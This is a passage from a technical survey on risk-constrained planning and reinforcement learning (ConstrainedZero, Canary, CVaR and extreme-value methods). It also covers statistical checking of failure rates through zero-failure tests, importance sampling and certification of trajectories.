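| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's preferred action, no search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

Most of ConstrainedZero's performance comes from its network. Adding search clearly improved the reward only in the aircraft task. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of safety and reward on the localisation task than BetaZero, which penalises failures in its reward. It also did not require Moss and colleagues to try penalties from 10 to 1,000 to find a suitable one. The failure rates are uncertain, since five failures in 100 runs are consistent with a true risk of 11%.

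### Does a moving threshold keep to the limit?

The planner does not guarantee the user's Δ, because it always uses the larger of Δ and the adapted threshold. Adaptation can therefore only loosen the limit. If the safest action found has an estimated risk of 30%, the planner accepts 30%, even if Δ is lower. This is reasonable when nothing safer exists, but it makes Δ a target rather than a limit.

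The conformal theory doesn't help either. In the original method, a miss makes the next margin more cautious, but here a miss is a risk estimate above the threshold, and it makes the planner accept more risk. Even if the share of estimates above the threshold settled at exactly 1%, that would not establish how often missions fail. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may cause deviations from the target.

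With their step size of 0.00001, the update also barely moves the threshold. Raising it from 1% to 2% takes about a thousand misses, so most of the adaptation must come from the rule that at least one action qualifies. That rule can leave the threshold too high. Suppose the first two actions tried have estimated risks of 30% and 25%, which raises the threshold to 25%. The search then adds a third action with a risk of 0.5%, and another visit lowers the second action's estimate to 24%. Under the published procedure, the threshold falls by only 0.00001 percentage points per update, so it stays near 25%. The planner may then choose the second action for its higher reward, even though the third is much safer. Adding a fourth action would reset the threshold, but the localisation and aircraft tasks have only three.

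The poor results with a fixed threshold are weaker evidence for adapting it than they seem. The planner multiplies the score of each disallowed action by zero. If no action qualifies, all scores are zero and the choice no longer depends on risk, which could explain the failure rates of 66% and 69%. A fairer comparison would keep Δ fixed but have the planner choose the action with the lowest estimated risk when none qualifies. A designer who uses ConstrainedZero could adopt that rule and log every decision whose estimated risk exceeds Δ.

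The later paper *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) argues that existing *anytime* methods, which can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far, do not reliably ensure safety. Its planner returns to pruning dangerous actions from the tree during the search, and the paper offers a proof of convergence. The proof covers what happens as the search continues, so a vehicle with a fraction of a second to decide still depends on the quality of its early risk estimates.

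## Training policies under a value-at-risk limit

Dynamic programming needs the probability of every outcome, but a designer often has only a simulator. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) runs a policy for many *episodes*, each a complete attempt at the task, and records the reward and cost of every step. It then changes the policy slightly to make actions with good results more likely, and repeats this over millions of steps.

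Most safe RL methods limit the average total cost per episode, which only weakly constrains rare disasters. A limit of 25 allows a policy that always costs 20, but also one that costs nothing in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2%. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality turns a limit on the average into a bound on risk, but a weak one. To guarantee that at most 2% of episodes cost more than ℓ, the average must be at most ℓ/50.

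A value-at-risk limit restricts the frequency directly. Let C be the total cost of an episode and ℓ the cost limit. The policy must satisfy

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε,

which is the same as VaR_ε(C) ≤ ℓ. If an episode is a whole mission, each collision costs 1 and ℓ = 0, then ε is the mission risk limit Δ.

### Learning from failures that rarely happen

Training uses each batch of episodes to estimate the policy's distance from the limit and the *gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to reduce the risk. When ε is small, most episodes in a batch contribute nothing to some estimators. The table shows how many contribute in a batch of N = 10,000, with ε = 0.1% and a true violation probability of p = 0.05%.

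| Estimator | Episodes that contribute | Number in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator, 1 if C > ℓ and 0 otherwise | Those that cost more than ℓ | 5 |
| CVaR | Those that cost more than the value-at-risk | 10 |
| Extreme-value fit | Those above a lower boundary, here the costliest fifth | 2,000 |
| Mean and variance, for Cantelli's inequality | Those with any cost | Up to 10,000 |

In a batch of N episodes with failure probability p, the share of failures has variance p(1 − p)/N. Relative to the square of the true value, this variance is (1 − p)/(pN), which grows roughly as 1/p when failures are rare. With 1,000 episodes and p = 2%, the typical error is 22% of the true value. At p = 0.01%, it is more than three times the true value, and about 90% of batches contain no failures and so give no direction for improvement.

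Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive the corresponding rates for the other estimators. The relative noise of CVaR grows as 1/ε because the estimate uses only the worst εN episodes. If costs have an upper bound, however, the estimated distance from the limit can become less noisy as ε shrinks, though the gradient still becomes noisier. A direct estimate of the quantile also depends on the few costs near it. For the mean and variance, the relative noise is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If costs are dense, as with energy use, f is close to 1 and the noise does not depend on ε.

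The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the mean and variance contain no information beyond the collision rate, and estimating them is as hard as counting failures.

Dense costs are not sufficient either. Tangri and Calliess assume that the average of C⁴ stays within a fixed multiple of the square of the average of C², however small ε becomes. Suppose one episode in 10,000 costs 1,000 and the rest cost 1. Nearly all the variance comes from the expensive episodes, yet a batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The estimated variance is then zero, and the policy appears safe for any ℓ above 1. The method therefore suits risks that build up through ordinary costs, such as a draining battery, better than failures that come without warning.

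### A limit on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess call their method Canary. It replaces the value-at-risk limit with two conditions on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost:

- μ ≤ ℓ,
- (1/ε − 1) · σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

The policy must satisfy μ + κσ ≤ ℓ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost, ℓ is the cost limit, and κ is the Cantelli multiplier from the earlier table. If the allowed probability of exceeding the limit is ε = 2%, κ is exactly 7. With ℓ = 150 and σ = 10, the average cost can then be at most 80, whereas a Gaussian multiplier would allow 129.

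RL algorithms assign credit step by step, but the variance depends on the square of the whole episode's cost. Canary splits that square into steps. If c_t is the cost at step t and y_t the cost accumulated before it, then without discounting

C² = sum over all steps of (c_t² + 2 · y_t · c_t).

For costs of 1, 2 and 3, the terms are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 6² = 36. The same step cost adds a larger term when more cost has already built up in the episode. The policy therefore needs the accumulated cost y_t as an input, so Canary adds it to the state. The survival flag in dynamic programming has a similar purpose, but it records only whether a violation has occurred.

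Canary extends *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), a 2017 method that changes the policy only a little at a time because its estimates hold only near the current policy. Sometimes no small change meets both conditions, so the algorithm has three kinds of update:

1. If a small change can meet both conditions, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.
2. If a small change can meet only the condition on the mean, keep to that condition and bring the second one as close to being met as possible.
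3. If the mean itself is out of reach, ignore reward and reduce the mean as much as possible.

None of the three guarantees that the new policy meets the value-at-risk limit.

### Tests at a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. The cost limits were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively.

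They trained each method in each environment with 30 different random seeds. Each entry below gives the average violation rate over the second half of training, the share of seeds whose rate was at most 2%, and the average reward.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CPO with a failure indicator | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
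| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPPO, also with a CVaR limit | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| PPO, no safety limit | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate everywhere, but in EcoAnt it earned only 6% of the reward of unconstrained training. Much of that loss may be unavoidable, since the unconstrained robot exceeded its battery budget in most episodes. CPO is therefore a more useful comparison. It had a violation rate of 3.0% and earned 2.5 times as much reward as Canary, which used only a tenth of the risk it was allowed. CPO might have met the 2% limit with an ε of 1%, but every method ran with the same ε. Comparing rewards at equal measured risk would better show which method to use.

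On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO were each safe on 26 of 30 seeds. CVaR-CPO earned more reward, though the difference is small relative to the variation between seeds. Canary's violation rate was lower and fluctuated about half as much during training.

Someone who trains a single Canary policy for PointGoal or IcyLake has roughly a one in eight chance of getting an unsafe one, so Tangri and Calliess are generous in describing Canary as the only method that reliably satisfies the limit in every environment. The reported spread between seeds also implies that at least one IcyLake run failed by a wide margin, with a violation rate of about 10% or more. Tuning doesn't explain Canary's lead, however, since they tuned only CPPO.

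Canary's guarantee did not apply in EcoAnt and PointGoal, two of the three environments. Averaged over the second half of training, every seed there broke the second condition, which requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. The typical gap was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those gaps, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 2.6% in EcoAnt and 3.8% in PointGoal. Most runs still met the 2% limit because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows for.

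In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds satisfied the condition by a margin, so their policies earned less reward than even Cantelli's inequality would have allowed. In a separate IcyLake test with a cost limit of 15 and 500 seeds, violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of ε.

Despite the wide gaps, a designer who relied on a Gaussian model would have greatly underestimated the violation rates. A Gaussian tail predicts a rate on the order of 10⁻⁹ for EcoAnt, where the gap was 6.1 standard deviations, and 10⁻⁷ for PointGoal, where it was 5.0. The measured rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher in PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess collected these episodes while the policy was still changing, so a few bad updates could account for part of the discrepancy.

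### Other ways to control the tail

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) had already trained policies under both chance constraints and CVaR limits. Their method adds a penalty λ for each failed episode and raises λ while failures are too frequent, much like the penalty search in dynamic programming. Some of their algorithms also add accumulated cost to the state. They prove that training converges, but only to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change can improve.

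In one test, a buyer decides when to accept a price that doubles or halves at every step. The total cost may reach 3 with a probability of at most 5%. The policy trained on failure counts had a value-at-risk of 2.0, well below the limit of 3, but its average cost was 1.99, compared with 1.18 without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute similar slack under their CVaR limit to local optimality. They used 500,000 simulated trajectories, enough for about 25,000 failures at a 5% rate, so noise did not cause the slack. Robot simulators can rarely supply that many trajectories per update.

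*Extreme value theory* offers a way to use more of the data. Above a high enough boundary u, the excess cost of many distributions approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which has a scale s and a shape ξ. If a fraction a of episodes cost more than u, the value-at-risk at a smaller ε is

u + (s/ξ) · ((a/ε)^ξ − 1).

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit this distribution during training and keep the estimated extreme quantile below the cost limit. They also replay episodes with extreme costs or rewards more often and reuse data from earlier policies to enlarge the sample.

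The estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in ξ as ε shrinks. With u = 10, s = 5 and a = 20%, increasing ξ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the value-at-risk at 2% from 24.6 to 28.9, but at 0.1% it raises it from 57 to 102. Gao and colleagues report good results with only 20 samples in the fit. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error in ξ with 20 samples is about 0.27, larger than the 0.2 change in this example.

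They also prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression, but the proof assumes that both methods use the same number of samples. In fact, the tail fit has fewer, because it uses only costs above the boundary. When a fifth of episodes exceed the boundary and the target is 2%, the variance is 82% lower by their formula, but only 8% lower after correcting for the smaller sample. Reusing old data therefore matters more than the theorem suggests.

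Gao and colleagues set the boundary at the average cost, which may be too low for the Pareto approximation. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones. They report "zero violations", but their training curves over six seeds show only that the *average* cost stayed within its limit of 25, not what share of episodes exceeded it.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. For a loss Z, each has the form

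the minimum over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

and g(x) = max(0, x)/ε gives CVaR. For a fixed t, the problem becomes ordinary RL with a modified reward, so standard algorithms such as PPO can solve it. Under certain conditions, replacing the constraints with prices loses nothing, which Lee and colleagues say earlier work could not show.

However, they apply the risk measure to individual steps, not to the episode total. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 at every step in 5% of its 100-step episodes, and another has a cost of 1 at five steps of every episode. Without discounting, the two have the same distribution of step costs and therefore the same step-level CVaR. But the first has a 5% chance of a total episode cost of 100, while the second always has a total of 5. A designer who needs to limit the episode total would have to add a separate constraint.

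Language-model training has begun to use similar constraints. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tune a model on new data while limiting the share of safety examples on which it becomes much less likely to give a known safe answer. The negative log-probability of that answer may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. They enforce a smooth condition that, with their test settings, keeps the average increase at or below 0.005, counting decreases as zero. The 5% limit then follows from Markov's inequality. In one test, where half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a classifier flagged 34% of the model's answers to new harmful prompts, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% before fine-tuning. The 5% is therefore not a limit on harmful outputs, and Entesari and Fazlyab leave a constraint on the model's own answers to future work. In *Reinforcement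 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) instead limit the chance that training returns a model whose average harmfulness is too high. Their algorithm returns no model if a final safety test fails.

### Safety during training and afterwards

A policy that meets its limit after training may have exceeded it many times during training. Even if every policy during training had a violation rate of exactly 2%, 100,000 episodes would include about 2,000 violations. Early policies are usually worse. In the IcyLake test with 500 seeds, the violation rate stayed near 35% for a while before it fell. This kind of training should be done in a simulator unless violations do little harm.

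Tangri and Calliess do prove a bound on how far a single update can break Canary's conditions. It is proportional to

√(2δ) · γ_c / (1 − γ_c)²,

where δ limits the size of the update and γ_c is the discount on future costs. With their δ of 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, this factor is already 1,400. The tests used γ_c = 1, for which it is infinite, so the theorem gives no protection there. It also leaves out errors from estimating costs with a finite sample. Gao and colleagues prove a bound for each update too, but it concerns the expected cost.

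The violation rates in the table can't be used to certify a final policy either, because they average over policies that were still changing. A run with an average rate of 1% could end with a policy whose rate is 5%. The designer should freeze one policy and measure its violation rate on new episodes that weren't used to choose it.

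## Checking the failure rate a system delivers

A designer can check a planner, like a trained policy, by counting failures in fresh runs, but has to know what to compare the count with. Three numbers are easily confused: the limit Δ that the designer sets, the risk that the planner computes for its plan, and the failure rate in *closed loop*, when the vehicle measures, replans and reacts as it would in operation.

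### Finding the cause of a gap

A computed risk below the limit means that the plan had no profitable use for the rest of its allowance. A gap between the computed risk and the closed-loop rate is harder to read, because several causes overlap. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) names three for its own controller: replanning adds some robustness, the sample-size formula is not tight, and the proof uses Markov's inequality, which is loose. A wrong model can push the rate the other way. The designer can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time:

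1. Simulate the first plan, with its feedback but without replanning, in the planner's own model. Any difference from the computed risk comes from loose bounds or approximations.
2. Simulate the same plan in the most detailed simulator available, or run it on the real machine. The change from step 1 comes from the model.
3. Switch replanning on. The change from step 2 comes from replanning.

Suppose the limit is 1%, the computed risk is 0.9%, and the three steps give 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.3%. The final rate is well below the limit, but only because replanning compensates for a model error that triples the risk from 0.4% to 1.2%. If the solver runs out of time and the vehicle has to follow an old plan, the risk will exceed the limit.

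Bartos and colleagues published enough data for part of this comparison. The temperature in their simulated building had to stay above 21 °C with a probability of at least 70% at every step, so the limit on violations was 30%. The table gives the violation rate at the worst of ten steps over 5,000 runs, along with the costs.

| Controller | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, without replanning | 30.4% | −18.85 |
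| Their method | 30.6% | −18.86 |
| Their method with a looser terminal condition | 30.3% | −19.65 |
| Worst-case planning within a probable disturbance range | 8.8% | −18.72 |
| Indirect feedback with a changing feedback law | 100% | −115.67 |

The first three rates are slightly above 30%, but the standard error is 0.65 percentage points, and the measured rate at the worst of ten steps is usually a little higher than the true rate. Replanning hardly changed the risk. The fourth controller used less than a third of its allowed risk, but this raised its cost only modestly. The last controller violated an assumption of the proof for indirect feedback, which requires a fixed feedback law. Its very low cost doesn't make it usable, because the room was too cold in every run at the worst step.

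Other systems also commonly fail less often than their limit allows. *Adaptive MPC with Chance Constraints for FIR Systems* (2018) allowed a 30% violation rate, but the highest rate in 10,000 simulations was about 19%. Its controller enforces the constraint for every model consistent with the data, so some of the gap comes from uncertainty about which model is right. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (2014) set a 20% limit. A method based on a confidence region gave 14.4% violations, while computing the margin directly gave 20% at a lower cost. Both figures are averages over six steps, so the rate at a single step could have exceeded the limit.

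### How many runs a claim needs

If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound, the designer finds the p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and ln 20 is about 3,

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in a billion takes about three billion. A test can allow some failures, but it then needs more runs. The designer has to fix the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance, because extending a test until it passes invalidates the confidence level.

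| Failures permitted | 95% upper bound | Runs to show 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The shortest test is the one a good planner is most likely to fail. A planner whose true risk is 0.005%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, but about a three-quarters chance of passing the test that permits ten failures. A planner designed to run right at the 0.01% limit will almost always fail either test.

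Running enough simulations soon takes too long. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner in a detailed simulator, where 2,000 runs took 26 hours. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take 16 days on one machine, and three billion would take about 4,500 years. They saw no collisions in the 2,000 runs, which shows only that the collision risk under the simulated conditions was below about 0.15%.

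A planner can also apply the zero-failure test to each plan before using it. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, do this for a simulated car near a pedestrian and an ambulance. To show a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, they check each two-second plan against 59 fresh samples of the other road users' movements. They point out that a plan that fails the check may still have a risk below 5%.

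They then estimated the risk of 251 plans that had passed, using 10,000 more samples for each, and 250 were below 5%. They consider this consistent with the 95% confidence level, but it is weak evidence because the theorem limits the chance that a plan is too risky *and* passes, not the share of risky plans among those that pass. If every plan had a risk of 6%, only 2.6% would pass, and all of those would be over the limit. The certificate also applies to a plan carried out as written, so it bounds the computed risk and not the closed-loop failure rate.

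### Making failures common on purpose

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating unusually bad noise and correcting for it afterwards. Let P be the real noise distribution.

1. Choose another distribution Q under which failures happen often. Q must be able to produce every noise sequence that causes a failure under P.
2. Simulate n runs with noise from Q.
3. Give each run the weight w = P(noise)/Q(noise), which is small if Q made that noise much likelier than it really is.
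4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by n.

The average of this estimate equals the true failure probability, because a sequence that Q produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much.

For the vehicle beside the wall, with σ = 0.1 m and a margin of 0.37 m, the true risk is 0.01%. If the sampling distribution Q shifts the average error to the wall, half the runs fail, and those runs have an average weight of 0.0002. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the estimate is 6.5% of the true risk. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.4 million runs to match that accuracy.

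A real vehicle can collide in many ways, and no single shift of the noise distribution covers them all. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) therefore combines several shifts. For each time step, vehicle part and obstacle, the method finds the most likely state in which that part touches the obstacle, and builds a noise distribution under which the vehicle reaches that state on average. It keeps the distributions for the most likely collisions, adds the unmodified noise distribution P, and samples from the mixture. After each small batch of samples, it adjusts the mixture's proportions to reduce the variance of the estimate, using an update rule from earlier work in statistics.

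In a test on a simulated aeroplane with a collision risk of about 0.4%, the method used nine shifted distributions. With 1,000 runs, its average standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation would need about 24 times as many runs for the same precision, but each run takes about half as long, so it would take roughly 12 times as long overall. Most of this saving comes from the shifted distributions, since sampling from them in fixed proportions gave a standard error of 0.048 percentage points. Adapting the proportions mainly guards against an occasional failed run with a huge weight.

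A standard error is not a guarantee, however. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. They draw a fraction α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from P, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

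p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where p̂ is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted failures.

In their test with an adaptive cruise controller, the gap between this bound and the true failure rate shrank at about 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the ordinary bound. But at 95% confidence and α = 1/2, the last term is about 17/n, so showing that the failure rate is at most 0.01% takes at least 172,000 runs, nearly six times as many as the zero-failure test. Even with an ideal choice of region, the new bound becomes tighter than the ordinary one only after as many runs as would produce about 90 failures in ordinary simulation. Importance sampling can therefore estimate a small risk with relatively few runs, but still needs many to prove the estimate.

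### The failure that the sampler misses

Suppose the vehicle drives midway between two walls, with a 0.01% risk of hitting each. If Q shifts the error only towards the left wall, about one run in 20 trillion hits the right wall. The estimate settles at 0.01%, although the true risk is 0.02%. Its standard error is small and shrinks with more runs, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

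Adaptive methods can make the same mistake because they concentrate samples near the failures they have already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, in which a thin-tailed sampler misses the third and returns a biased estimate. The paper's remedy is a heavier-tailed distribution, which places more samples far from the known failures.

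Schmerling and Pavone include P in the mixture for the same reason. Including P limits the weights but doesn't guarantee that the runs will find every kind of failure. If 100 of 1,000 runs use unmodified noise, the chance that any of those 100 hits the right wall is 1%. If one does, its weight is about 10, and the estimate jumps from 0.01% to about 1%. A jump caused by one heavily weighted run is a sign that Q is missing a kind of failure.

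It is safer to search for different kinds of failure first and then estimate their probability. Warner and colleagues compared two search methods on the truck planner, in a scenario where a car cuts in front of the truck and noise distorts the car's perceived position. The first method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the noise. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but they followed a similar pattern. The second trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and resulted from much more likely noise.

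Both methods choose the noise to cause collisions, so neither percentage is a failure rate. The noise model also described the worst acceptable sensor, not a real one that had been measured. The searches show what the planner can't handle. To estimate how often it fails, a designer could add a distribution to Q for each pattern found and run importance sampling with measured noise.

### Certifying one trajectory before using it

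A planner may have only milliseconds to check a trajectory it has just produced. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the computation for this check to an earlier stage.

1. In advance, run the expensive model for selected values of the uncertain parameters and fit a *surrogate*, a cheap formula that approximates each constraint along the trajectory. The formula is a polynomial if the distribution of the parameters is known. Otherwise it can come from kernel regression, which interpolates between sampled results.
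2. When the decision is due, draw m parameter values and evaluate the surrogate for every constraint at every time on a fixed grid.
3. For each of the K combinations of constraint and time, estimate the value-at-risk at level ε. To allow for sampling error, use the quantile at 1 − ε + √(ln(2K/β)/(2m)) instead of 1 − ε.
4. Take the largest of these K values and add the surrogate's maximum error. Accept the trajectory if the result is zero or less.

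The test case was an industrial crystalliser with limits on crystal size and on how much it varies. Direct simulation took 7,165 milliseconds, the polynomial surrogate 0.034 and the kernel surrogate 0.189. These times exclude the fitting in step 1. Both surrogates tracked the direct simulation closely, but the test did not produce a valid certificate. With 2 constraints, 301 times and ε = 10%, the theorem needs at least 505 samples for 95% confidence. The test used 200, so the quantile in step 3 would be above 100%. Santra and colleagues acknowledge this and call the resulting curves risk indicators.

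They also warn that the result does not limit the violation probability of the whole trajectory. A certificate at 10% means that each of the 602 combinations has a violation probability of at most 10%. The union bound gives 602 × 10% for the whole trajectory, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. Dividing 10% among the combinations would require about 180 million samples.

The designer can get a joint guarantee from the same surrogate with less computation. This involves recording the largest violation anywhere on the grid for each parameter value, as in the earlier value-at-risk formulation for whole missions, and applying the zero-failure test to these maxima. For a 10% limit at 95% confidence, 29 samples are enough if none shows a violation after the surrogate error is added to its maximum. Neither version covers the time between grid points.

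### When a correct calculation gives a false number

A designer can follow every step above correctly and still get the wrong risk if the inputs are wrong. Each common cause can be detected in the data.

When errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, a Gaussian model can understate small risks by orders of magnitude, as the trained policies showed. Large errors are then more common, relative to moderate ones, than the model predicts. Among 100,000 errors, a Gaussian model predicts 4,550 beyond two standard deviations and 6 beyond four. A Laplace distribution with the same variance gives 5,910 and 349, so a check at two standard deviations would miss most of the difference.

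**Correlated errors.** The earlier margin of 0.47 m, which gave a 1% risk over sixteen gusts, assumed that the gusts were independent. If neighbouring gusts have a correlation of 0.5, the combined spread grows from 20 to 33 cm and the risk rises to 8%. A histogram of single gusts looks correct in both cases, so the designer should also plot each prediction error against the one before it to see whether one helps to predict the next. Correlation also weakens the test itself. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) measures violation rates over 10,000 consecutive steps of one simulation and finds little conservativeness. This is a reasonable way to measure an average, but 10,000 correlated steps contain less information than 10,000 separate runs, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them.

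If the planner and the simulator contain the same mistake, their risk estimates agree but are both wrong. Dietrich and colleagues designed a cruise-control test in which the simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², while the simulated car managed only 3 m/s². A simulator that also assumed 8 m/s² would not have revealed the resulting collisions. Signs of a shared fault include prediction errors in real driving logs that do not average zero, and a failure rate that changes sharply when the designer varies friction, delay or braking strength within plausible limits. For a planner and its backup, the sign is that they fail in the same runs more often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

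**Violations between time steps.** A car at 10 m/s that is checked for collisions every half second moves 5 m between checks, so its path can pass through a post without any check detecting it. The designer can test for this by replaying the same paths with finer checks and seeing whether the number of failed runs rises. The sum of step risks can't be used for this test because it rises with finer steps anyway.

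**Changed conditions.** Calibrated margins assume that new runs are exchangeable with old ones. If a margin should fail in 1% of runs, 10 failures in the last 300 suggest that conditions have changed, because chance would produce that many only about once in a thousand times. Counting failures separately for rain, night or heavy traffic also helps, because a correct overall rate can hide a bad one in a rare condition. Margin failures are far more frequent than collisions, so they reveal a change much sooner.

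### Where more caution stops buying safety

How much performance a planner loses when Δ is lowered varies greatly between tasks. *Risk-bounded Programming on Continuous State* (Williams, 2016) shows a plot by Blackmore of fuel use against Δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, with risk divided equally among the steps. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for a simulated quadrotor whose planner searches a graph of sampled states. The first two rows are for an open space with obstacles and the last two are for an indoor one.

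| Task and graph size | Δ = 0.1% | Δ = 1% | Δ = 2% | Δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 4,000 samples | 2.11 | 2.02 | – | 1.97 |
| Obstacles, 8,000 samples | 2.11 | 2.08 | – | 1.88 |
| Indoors, 2,000 samples | – | – | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| Indoors, 4,000 samples | – | – | 1.85 | 1.31 |

In the first task, cutting the risk fifty-fold raised the cost by only 7% to 12%. Indoors, cutting the risk from 5% to 2% raised the cost by 41% with the larger graph, because the quadrotor had to take a longer route. With the smaller graph, the same cut more than doubled the cost, so a poor search caused much of the increase that seemed to come from lowering the risk.

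A failed search also doesn't prove that Δ is too strict, because the planner may have missed a plan that exists. A comparison planner based on random trees found no plan for the first task at 0.1%, and none indoors at either limit, although plans existed.

A designer can produce such a curve for a new system as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred representative situations, including difficult ones, and use the same situations and random noise at every Δ.
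2. Choose values of Δ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and so on.
3. Run the full system in closed loop. Record whether the planner found a first plan, whether it later lost it, the cost, the computed risk and any failure. Include failures that happen while a backup is in control.
4. Plot the share of situations that the planner solved from start to finish.
5. Plot the average cost only for situations solved at every Δ. Otherwise a strict limit can look cheap because it eliminates the expensive cases.
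6. Plot the measured failure rate with its upper bound, using importance sampling where failures are rare.

Once the measured failure rate levels off, more caution no longer improves safety, but it can still worsen the plan's objective value or reduce the share of solved cases. For example, suppose the vehicle beside the wall has a 0.05% risk from sensor faults that no margin prevents, and the available clearance varies uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6 m across situations.

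| Δ | Margin | Situations solved | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 m | 92% | 1.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.31 m | 73% | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | 0.37 m | 57% | 0.06% |
| 0.001% | 0.43 m | 43% | 0.051% |

The step from 1% to 0.1% removes most of the risk. The last step lowers the risk by only 0.009 percentage points and makes another 14% of all situations unsolvable, so the designer would do better to fix the sensor. The designer would need about half a million ordinary simulation runs at each setting to detect so small a drop in risk, but only a few hundred to see the loss of solvable situations.
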